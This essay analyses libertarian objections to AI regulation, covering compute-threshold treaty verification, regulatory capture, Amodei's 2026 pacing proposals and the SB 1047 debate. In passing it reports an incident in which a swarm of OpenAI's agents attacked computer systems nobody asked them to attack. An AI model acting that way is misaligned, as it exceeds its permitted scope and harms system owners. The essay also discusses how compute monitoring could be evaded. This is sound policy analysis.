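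Defenders of a treaty answer that frontier AI is still more like uranium than software, because training it takes thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Some people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers, as Thierer wrote, but nobody has trained a frontier model that way. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. The monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre. A state can inspect such buildings without making anyone wear a camera.

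### Who would inspect what

The charge of world government is hard to test against vague proposals, but researchers at MIRI have written a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

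| What the treaty covers | Rule | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Inspectors, backed by national intelligence agencies |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval | Coalition authorities monitor each run |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Nobody |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place | Only in monitored sites | Inspectors with continuing physical access, later devices on the chips |
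| New AI chips | Tracked from the factory | The coalition, through the supply chain |
| Research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned | National law, backed by several forms of verification |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would cover some universities and start-ups but not home computers. The limit on training would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in early 2025. Training it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the maximum. People could still use existing models.

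An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. Scher and colleagues accept the first step of the critics' argument. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that even a pause by both countries would gain only a couple of years before someone else did. So the coalition would draw in other countries with security guarantees and access to AI, use sanctions where those failed, and suppress any remaining projects. The halt could last for decades. They admit that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course creates more.

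This arrangement has no taxes, courts or army of its own, and no authority over anything except AI and the chips and research behind it. Rival states also survive, which is the crucial test on Caplan's theory. Future Chinese leaders could still see how people live in Taiwan or France. But two governments, one of them a dictatorship, would decide for everyone what computing is allowed, and a researcher who disliked the rules could not move to a country with different ones. Cato's objection about having nowhere to go applies in full to that one activity.

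The ban on research is the part that bears out Barnett's prediction. Defenders of a treaty can truthfully say that its rules on chips target data centres, not individuals, but they can't say the same of a ban on ideas, because individuals are the ones who have ideas. Scher and colleagues want to keep the ban as narrow as possible and point to existing limits on nuclear and chemical research. Free countries have had those limits without becoming tyrannies, but the limits haven't always kept information secret. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb even though the government went to court to stop it.

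### As training gets cheaper

Both sides can agree that governments could monitor AI today without watching everyone. They disagree about what happens after ten or twenty years of a ban, when the same capability takes far less computing. Barnett cited an estimate that in computer vision the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every nine months. Suppose some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP now. The table shows how long the computing it needs would stay above MIRI's thresholds at that rate, and at two slower rates that a ban on research might achieve.

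| Computing needed halves every | Falls below the 10^24 ban after | Falls below 10^22, where nobody checks, after |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 18 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 3 years | 20 years | 40 years |

The council could lower the thresholds as training got cheaper, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2023, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. Even without a reduction, if each H100 does a thousand trillion useful operations a second, a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. The owner would be breaking the law long before then, but inspectors would not be monitoring the cluster. If the thresholds fell another hundredfold, inspectors would have to monitor single workstations, and AI would have become the kind of danger for which Bostrom imagined the freedom tag.

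A plan that lets AI advance slowly can tolerate less perfect monitoring than one that stops it. Plan A argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This can be true only while the open projects keep advancing. Under MIRI's halt, legal projects stop advancing, so a secret project that made any progress at all would eventually pass them. The monitoring has to be closer to perfect as the halt gets longer and stricter.

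Researchers could find out much of this before anyone signs a treaty. They could set fixed tests of hacking and AI research ability, and record each year the smallest training run that produces a model able to pass them. The nine-month figure is for image recognition and may be wrong for the capabilities that matter. Researchers could also find out whether better algorithms depend on big computers. Barnett thought that progress came mostly from small experiments, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues assumed in their scenario that a shortage of computing for experiments held back even superhuman researchers. A cap on chips would also slow algorithmic progress if Kokotajlo and his colleagues are right, and the lower rows of the table would become more realistic. If Barnett is right, the cap would have little effect on that progress, and only the ban on ideas could slow it.

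Verification needs its own trials. Governments could ask one team to hide a forbidden training run inside a data centre officially used only to answer users' questions, and another team to find it. They could compare the number of chips factories have sold with the number inspectors can locate, and pay engineers to try to defeat the monitoring devices. They could also test whether many clusters of 16 chips in different cities can train one large model over the internet. If that works well, the limit on chips in one place would fail even without better algorithms, and inspectors would have to watch the connections between buildings as well as the buildings.

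## The charge of regulatory capture

Some of the people asking governments to control AI run the companies that build it. Libertarians distrust this because rules often end up serving the firms they apply to, usually by keeping out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. If it happens with AI, safety advocates will have helped a few rich companies gain a protected market.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

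The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how capture can happen without anyone lying. His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers could reward those who did.

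The model is most useful for explaining the details of a rule. In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act so that new coal power stations in effect had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to stop power companies from switching to western coal, and a simple limit on emissions would not have done that. The sulphur was damaging lungs and lakes, but the law cost more than it had to.

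In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next month Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believed that AI could bring disaster. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if licences protected them from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He added that people whose salaries or grants depend on alarm about AI are probably bootleggers too. In his view the bootleggers usually win. His example was the reforms after the 2008 financial crash. Politicians had said these would put an end to banks that were too big to fail, but the biggest banks grew bigger.

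### How compliance costs fall on large and small developers

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on audits, reports and lawyers. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on compliance. One with $20 million spends half, and probably closes or never opens. The large developer would also rather not pay, but if the law keeps out rivals who would have taken 1% of its sales, the developer keeps $500 million in revenue for $10 million.

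Legislators can exempt small firms. If the exemption ends at $500 million in revenue, a start-up pays nothing, while a company just above that threshold pays 2% of its revenue, a hundred times the large developer's share. That company threatens the leading developers more than any start-up does, though a 2% cost would put few firms of its size out of business.

Paperwork matters even less if the law covers only frontier AI, because anyone who can afford to train such a model can afford the lawyers. Delay harms newcomers much more than paperwork does. If a regulator takes three months to approve a model, an established company can keep selling its old one. A newcomer that spends $30 million a month on staff and chips has nothing to sell, so the wait costs it $90 million, nine times the yearly cost of the paperwork. So even someone who cares only about competition should worry more about prior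 approval than about a duty to report.

### Sacks against Anthropic

Anthropic was the obvious target of this charge because it asked for regulation more persistently than its rivals. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay based on a talk. He compared people watching AI develop to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when these people turn on the light, the creatures are real. He described himself as an optimist about technology who was also deeply afraid. He asked for little legislation and mostly wanted AI companies to listen to the public and publish more of what they knew.

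David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered about a week later that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

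The exemption answers the charge well for small firms, but not for mid-sized challengers. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence, since state legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring software. But his charge could hold even if Clark was truly frightened, because Anthropic could still gain from the laws that frightened legislators pass.

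### Amodei's call to slow down

The dispute became much bigger in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One reason was that AI had begun helping to build its own successors, which he thought could outpace anyone's ability to control them. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

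He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. This would need government support, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Democracies, he thought, should also seek an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as anyone could verify one.

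Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported him. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in July that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan with independent testing and an American-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, who would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

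Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still led the President's council of science advisers, was scornful. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the easiest way for the companies not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it". He told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic".

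Sacks is among the critics who allow some AI-specific regulation, which puts him closer to Hanson's view than to Andreessen's. In a Bloomberg interview that the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) summarised, he said safety was a company's basic obligation and the executives seemed to be bargaining over it. But he would accept standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors were truly independent.

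In Reason, Tosin Akintola called Amodei's plan naive and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Adam Thierer, who had criticised global AI regulation since 2023, told Akintola that good intentions would not remove the "realpolitik of global technological control". Amodei had partly conceded this when he admitted how hard it would be to check that neither America nor China was hiding models.

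### Evaluators and antitrust

Amodei borrowed the idea of evaluators from banking, the industry Andreessen had used as his example of capture. Akintola objected that embedded bank supervisors work for the government, and doubted that any federal agency could now be neutral. By contrast, Karpf (2026), who is not a libertarian, thought in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that private evaluators would be too weak without government enforcement. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company, but matching those employees' pay will make evaluators dependent on the industry's money. Karpf compared private evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved Enron's books.

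Both objections can be true, and legislators can't avoid both by choosing between public and private evaluators. They could reduce the danger by charging companies a levy, having an agency assign the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working for the companies for some years afterwards. A levy would at least stop a company from choosing who inspects it and what they earn.

People who wanted more regulation and people who wanted less were both suspicious of the request for antitrust relief. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Within days of the essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the four had coordinated to slow AI, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta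 had stayed out of the effort, citing liability and competition. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that the plaintiffs were now using his argument against his rivals.

Many libertarians think antitrust law does more harm than good, because a cartel that the state doesn't enforce soon falls apart as members cheat and newcomers undercut them. On that view, a private agreement to slow down is harmless, and an antitrust waiver removes a bad rule. But Amodei also wanted governments to make other frontier companies admit evaluators, as Anthropic had. Libertarians do fear cartels in which the state imposes an agreement among the leaders on everyone else. He gave them further grounds for suspicion when he wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

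### The five principles

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table adds their likely effect on competition.

| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small, because the cost is minor beside the cost of training |
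| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release, internal use or training | Delay hurts a newcomer with no older model to sell |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders | Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to this, so they would pay little extra |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors | Slows the leaders most |
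| Pacing | Limits on models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities | Depends on how legislators set the limits |

Pacing could either shrink or preserve the leading companies' advantage. If the law sets a ceiling on capability, companies that are behind can catch up while the leaders wait. If it lets every company improve at the same rate, today's leaders stay ahead.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted blocking decisions to follow a defined procedure so that officials could not act arbitrarily or in secret. That would help small firms, which have fewer connections in government. But firms would still need prior approval, a much heavier requirement than the transparency and audits Sacks was willing to accept.

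Anthropic's clearest commercial gain would come from the measures against China that Amodei attached to the five principles. He wanted to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power remotely, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation helps rivals sell something similar for less. Restricting it has serious security justifications, but a ban would protect Anthropic's prices even if it made nobody safer. In *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Martindale (2026) found that Western frontier developers favoured outside governance and that supporters of freely downloadable models were much less keen, as Andreessen's version of the theory predicts.

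Karpf thought that Amodei was sincere, but that all his proposals benefited Anthropic and that he wanted the industry to regulate itself. In the second essay, however, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and offered the government a veto. The essay's speed limit also weakens the claim that all his proposals benefited Anthropic, because it would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals if, as Karpf believed, Anthropic is winning the race.

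### Could the companies slow down alone?

The companies found it hard to answer Sacks's simple advice to stop building the thing they feared. On 15 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument at a conference in San Francisco. *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports him as saying that companies with doubts about a system should fix it before release, and that existing product liability was enough. Altman, who had backed Amodei three days earlier, warned at the same event that it was dangerous for a company to promise to slow down only if its rivals did.

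Amodei answered that a single defecting company could put the public at risk however carefully the others behaved. The arithmetic supports him. If the leading company is two months ahead and stops for six months, a rival reaches the same level only two months later than the leader would have, and the leader ends up four months behind. If all the leading companies stopped for six months, that level would be reached six months later, provided nobody further back caught up. American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so even a joint American stop could use up most of the lead.

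That is a good reason for a company not to stop alone if it fears what the whole industry will build, but a poor excuse for releasing a dangerous product. If a company's agents break into other people's computers, holding the agents back prevents that harm whatever competitors do. Product liability gives companies a reason to hold them back, though it does little to prevent the largest disasters. From 9 December, the European Union's strict product liability rules will cover stand-alone software, so victims will not need to prove that the maker was careless.

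In November Anthropic took some of Sacks's advice. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) lists the steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. It postponed training its next model from November to at least January, moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait could get longer.

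These steps show that a company can slow down alone, but also how little it is willing to do. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own delay is between a sixth and a quarter of what it thinks everyone needs. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. That rise doesn't prove that caution sells, because investors may have had other reasons to buy, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of motive.

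### Scott Alexander's reply

In October, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responded to cynics who questioned the motives of AI companies. Some had accused the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, and others of distracting people from present harms. The most popular accusation was regulatory capture. Alexander considered all these accusations plainly false and gave three arguments.

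Alexander began with experts who have no company to protect. In 2024 Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% thought safety research deserved higher priority. Alexander also named people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives. Yann LeCun, a famous AI researcher who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

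The survey makes it very hard to claim that executives invented the danger. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders worry as much as company staff. The figures he gives don't compare the two groups, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Researchers can also want more safety research without wanting Amodei's speed limit. But the examples of Kokotajlo and Coxon do undermine Andreessen's suggestion that people sound the alarm because they are paid to.

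Alexander next argued that company leaders had said the same things before they had companies. Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

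This is strong evidence about Amodei, because his 2026 plan closely resembles an idea from before he had a company to protect. Altman also wrote about superhuman AI as a threat to humanity in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. But people who have long held a belief can still notice that it is good for business, and the belief may make it harder for them to see when a convenient rule is bad.

Finally, Alexander said that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Akintola's article, written from the opposite side, contains some of the best evidence for this. Akintola warns executives who ask for regulation that politicians may go much further than they want, and cites a bill that would let the secretary of homeland security shut down powerful AI systems and another that would ban artificial superintelligence. A company that wanted to quietly burden its competitors would be unlikely to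 start by telling politicians that its product might kill people. Still, companies do make foolish bets, and one that expects regulation anyway has good reason to help write it.

Alexander refuted the accusation that the companies are lying, but Yandle's model doesn't require anyone to lie, since the bootleggers profited even though the Baptists were sincere. Proof that Amodei has feared AI since 2013 therefore can't show that a three-month approval process would be fair to newcomers. Critics often make the reverse mistake of treating a company's gain from a rule as evidence that the danger is imaginary. Sulphur pollution was a real danger, even though eastern coal producers profited from a rule against it.

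### Which firms backed which rules

If large companies regularly used AI safety to keep out competitors, one would expect them to have supported most of the rules. Until 2026, their record of support was mixed.

| Proposal | Firms or leaders in favour | Firms or leaders against |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for the most capable models, 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Andreessen Horowitz, IBM |
| California's SB 1047, a safety bill, 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
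| California's SB 53, a transparency law, 2025 | Anthropic | Technology trade associations |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Coordinated slowing, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Musk, Microsoft | Meta, Nvidia |

Google and Meta could afford compliance more easily than almost anyone, yet they fought SB 1047 and lobbied to stop states from regulating AI at all. They evidently expected the rules to cost them more than they would gain from weaker competition. Anthropic mostly took the other side, even though it was still smaller than its main rivals and a heavy fixed cost would have hurt it more.

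The last row of the table fits the theory better. Most of the companies that wanted a coordinated slowdown were already ahead. Meta was trying to catch up, and Nvidia sells the chips that a slower industry would buy later or not at all. Huang's interest in speed is at least as obvious as Amodei's in rules, and Andreessen's firm makes money when the start-ups it has stakes in can challenge the leaders. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's profits also has to discount Huang's and Andreessen's reassurances.

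OpenAI's record is the hardest to defend. It asked Congress to introduce licensing in 2023, when Congress was unlikely to do so, and fought SB 1047 a year later, when the California legislature was about to pass it. The company said it preferred federal rules, which is a respectable view but was also the least burdensome one for the company at the time.

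## Libertarian opposition to California's SB 1047

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did many libertarians. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risk, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit. Wiener rewrote the bill several times in response to critics, so whether an objection was fair often depends on when it was made.

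### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses in late August, applied its duties to any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. That number of operations is about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 more operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

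The bill listed three main kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same toll from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Harm done with information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

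Under the bill, before training a model, a developer would have to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan explaining its tests and safeguards. The developer would have to publish the plan, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and they could not punish employees or contractors for warning the attorney general about a dangerous model, even if the developer was breaking no law.

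The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The main fines applied only if a violation caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A court could also award damages or order the developer to change its practices.

### The first draft

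When the bill came out, the policy researcher Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Ball had ties to the Hoover Institution at the time and was a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, by the autumn. He was responding to an early version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which differed a good deal from the one that passed.

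| | First draft, February 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or with similar performance at any cost | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or accept extra rules | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Ban on training | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remained | No |
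| Official guidance and industry practice | Developers under the extra rules had to follow all of it | Developers had to consider it |
| Lying in safety statements | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
| Models a developer must be able to shut down | Unclear for copies held by others | Only those it controls |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, able to charge fees | An existing agency and a nine-member board |

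Ball was right about much of the first draft. A start-up that found a cheap way to match the best models could have come under the rules, and a developer would have struggled to follow every official and expert recommendation if they conflicted. But he was wrong that a developer who misjudged a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, later made a similar claim about developers who failed to anticipate misuse. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) came to the same conclusion. Wiener still dropped the perjury clause in August.

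### Models and misuse

On 27 August, the R Street Institute, the technology policy group TechFreedom and six other organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), they acknowledged the amendments but said the basic fault remained: "it regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted laws that punished people who misused AI.

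They were right that the final bill's main duties fell on the company that trained the model. But punishing misuse works only if there is a culprit whom the law can reach and deter. There may be no culprit if a model acts with little human oversight, as in the third kind of critical harm, and a terrorist who is ready to die will not fear a lawsuit. Libertarians who would let victims sue a careless manufacturer already accept that liability can extend beyond the person who directly caused the damage.

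In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 Is Amended*, Ball imagined a similar bill in 1984 that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with a computer. He thought it would have made computing worse. It probably would have, but the final SB 1047 was much narrower. It mainly required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harms involving their models.

The coalition also called the harms "entirely theoretical", which was a fair point in 2024 because no one had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. It also cited a study's conclusion that language models could not learn new skills independently and therefore posed no existential threat. This evidence was weaker, because a person who wants to build a weapon can supply the initiative that the model lacks.

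Ball made the argument better. He granted that if models became dangerous enough, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" of dealing with them. He did not think they had, and he wanted policy to respond to known facts rather than experts' forecasts. So he disagreed with the sponsors mostly about how large the danger was and how much proof to require before acting. Waiting for proof is risky because the proof might be a catastrophe. The danger was no longer theoretical after the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026, though that attack did far less than $500 million of damage.

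### Guarantees and reasonable care

In June, Adam Thierer of R Street and nine others had sent legislators a letter, which the International Center for Law & Economics hosts. ALEC Action (2024), another signatory, dates it to 14 June. They objected that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" before training began. Ball had also used the word "guarantee" in April, in an email that Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024).

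"Guarantee" exaggerated what even the early drafts required, though not absurdly. Under those drafts, a developer could avoid the extra rules only by reasonably excluding the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The letter criticized a later version of this clause, the "limited duty exemption". Four days after the letter, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed deleting the exemption. The remaining standard was "reasonable assurance", which Wiener changed to "reasonable care" in August.

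Reasonable care is what a sensible person would do in the same situation. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road has taken reasonable care, even if the car hits a child who runs out. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that the bill changed to this standard because models can behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm. The sponsors repeated this explanation in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill.

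The objection about guarantees therefore does not hold for the final text. The bill also required developers to assess each year the risk that their safety plan would not be enough, which suggests that they did not have to guarantee safety.

Ball's subtler worry was that the bill would amount to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Courts could treat the quality of a safety plan as relevant but not conclusive, and after a catastrophe a jury may well think that any plan that failed was a bad one. But developers already faced that danger. Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that ordinary American negligence law requires them to take reasonable care. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI made the opposite complaint, that developers would be liable only if they had skipped precautions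 listed in the bill, and argued that they should bear the risk of harm themselves. The bill's text is closer to the institute's reading, though Ball was predicting what juries would do with it.

Several narrower objections also fail. The bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate of the average market price of computing, which R Street thought nobody could establish. Giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on infrastructure was a critical harm only if the attack caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage, but Ball wrote that giving the instructions was enough. The bill also did not apply where it conflicted with federal law or a federal contract, which answers Ball's fear that developers would have to hand classified test results to California.

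### Open models

The objection about open models is stronger. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued in August that developers would stop publishing them if they were held responsible for other people's harmful modifications.

The shutdown rule caused some of the alarm. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford, said it would destroy open-source AI because nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Wiener answered that he had never meant the rule to cover such copies. The June wording was still ambiguous, as Brookings conceded, but the August amendments limited the rule to models the developer controls, so the objection was wrong from then on.

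Responsibility for modified copies was a more serious problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer remained responsible for a copy that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that published a dangerous model could hardly claim not to have foreseen such tampering, and a jury might decide that publishing the model was itself careless.

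The final text was unclear on this point. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that people were worried about. This was probably a drafting mistake, since both Ball and Mowshowitz assumed that the original developer would be responsible for other people's fine-tuning. But it supports Ball's complaint that legislators had rushed the bill.

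The bill would not have banned open models, and the $100 million threshold would have exempted almost all of them. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* summarises Mowshowitz's earlier reply to Ball's first article, in which he argued that even the first draft covered no open model that existed at the time and would exempt most future ones. Ball later said he meant future frontier models, and for those his concern had some merit. A company can withdraw a model kept on its own servers if something goes wrong, but it cannot withdraw published weights, so the bill's reasonable care standard would have required more precautions before an open release. That added burden is justified only if the models are dangerous.

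### Was it the precautionary principle?

Ball and the signatories of the June letter accused Wiener of writing the precautionary principle into law. The first draft largely did so, because it required developers to rule out danger or accept extra rules before they began training, and it prohibited training if an unreasonable risk remained.

The final bill fell between precaution and permissionless innovation. Developers had to test a model before release and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk, but they judged the risk themselves and needed no permit. If the attorney general disagreed, he would have to prove his case in court. An earlier version went further. The Assembly committee insisted in June that the bill created no licensing regime, but the amendments it was considering would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited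 auditor before release, which is close to a licence. Under the final bill, auditors checked compliance annually, and developers did not have to wait for an audit before releasing a model.

Supporters also described the bill as milder than it was. In July, Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. Six weeks later, Calvin listed the limit on fines for harmless violations as a new concession. Brookings then wrote that the amended bill allowed lawsuits only when a critical harm was imminent or had already happened, but a similar condition applied to the main fines, not to court orders. The state could have asked a judge to stop a careless developer before anyone was hurt. That was a modest use of state power, but a libertarian who accepts only liability after the fact had reason to oppose it.

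### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to trivial uses of a large model.

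Newsom rejected much of the libertarian case. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", wanted enforceable rules before a major catastrophe, and thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. His complaint that the bill ignored context resembled R Street's wish to regulate misuse. But R Street wanted fewer duties for developers, while a law that followed Newsom's reasoning might have covered many more companies.

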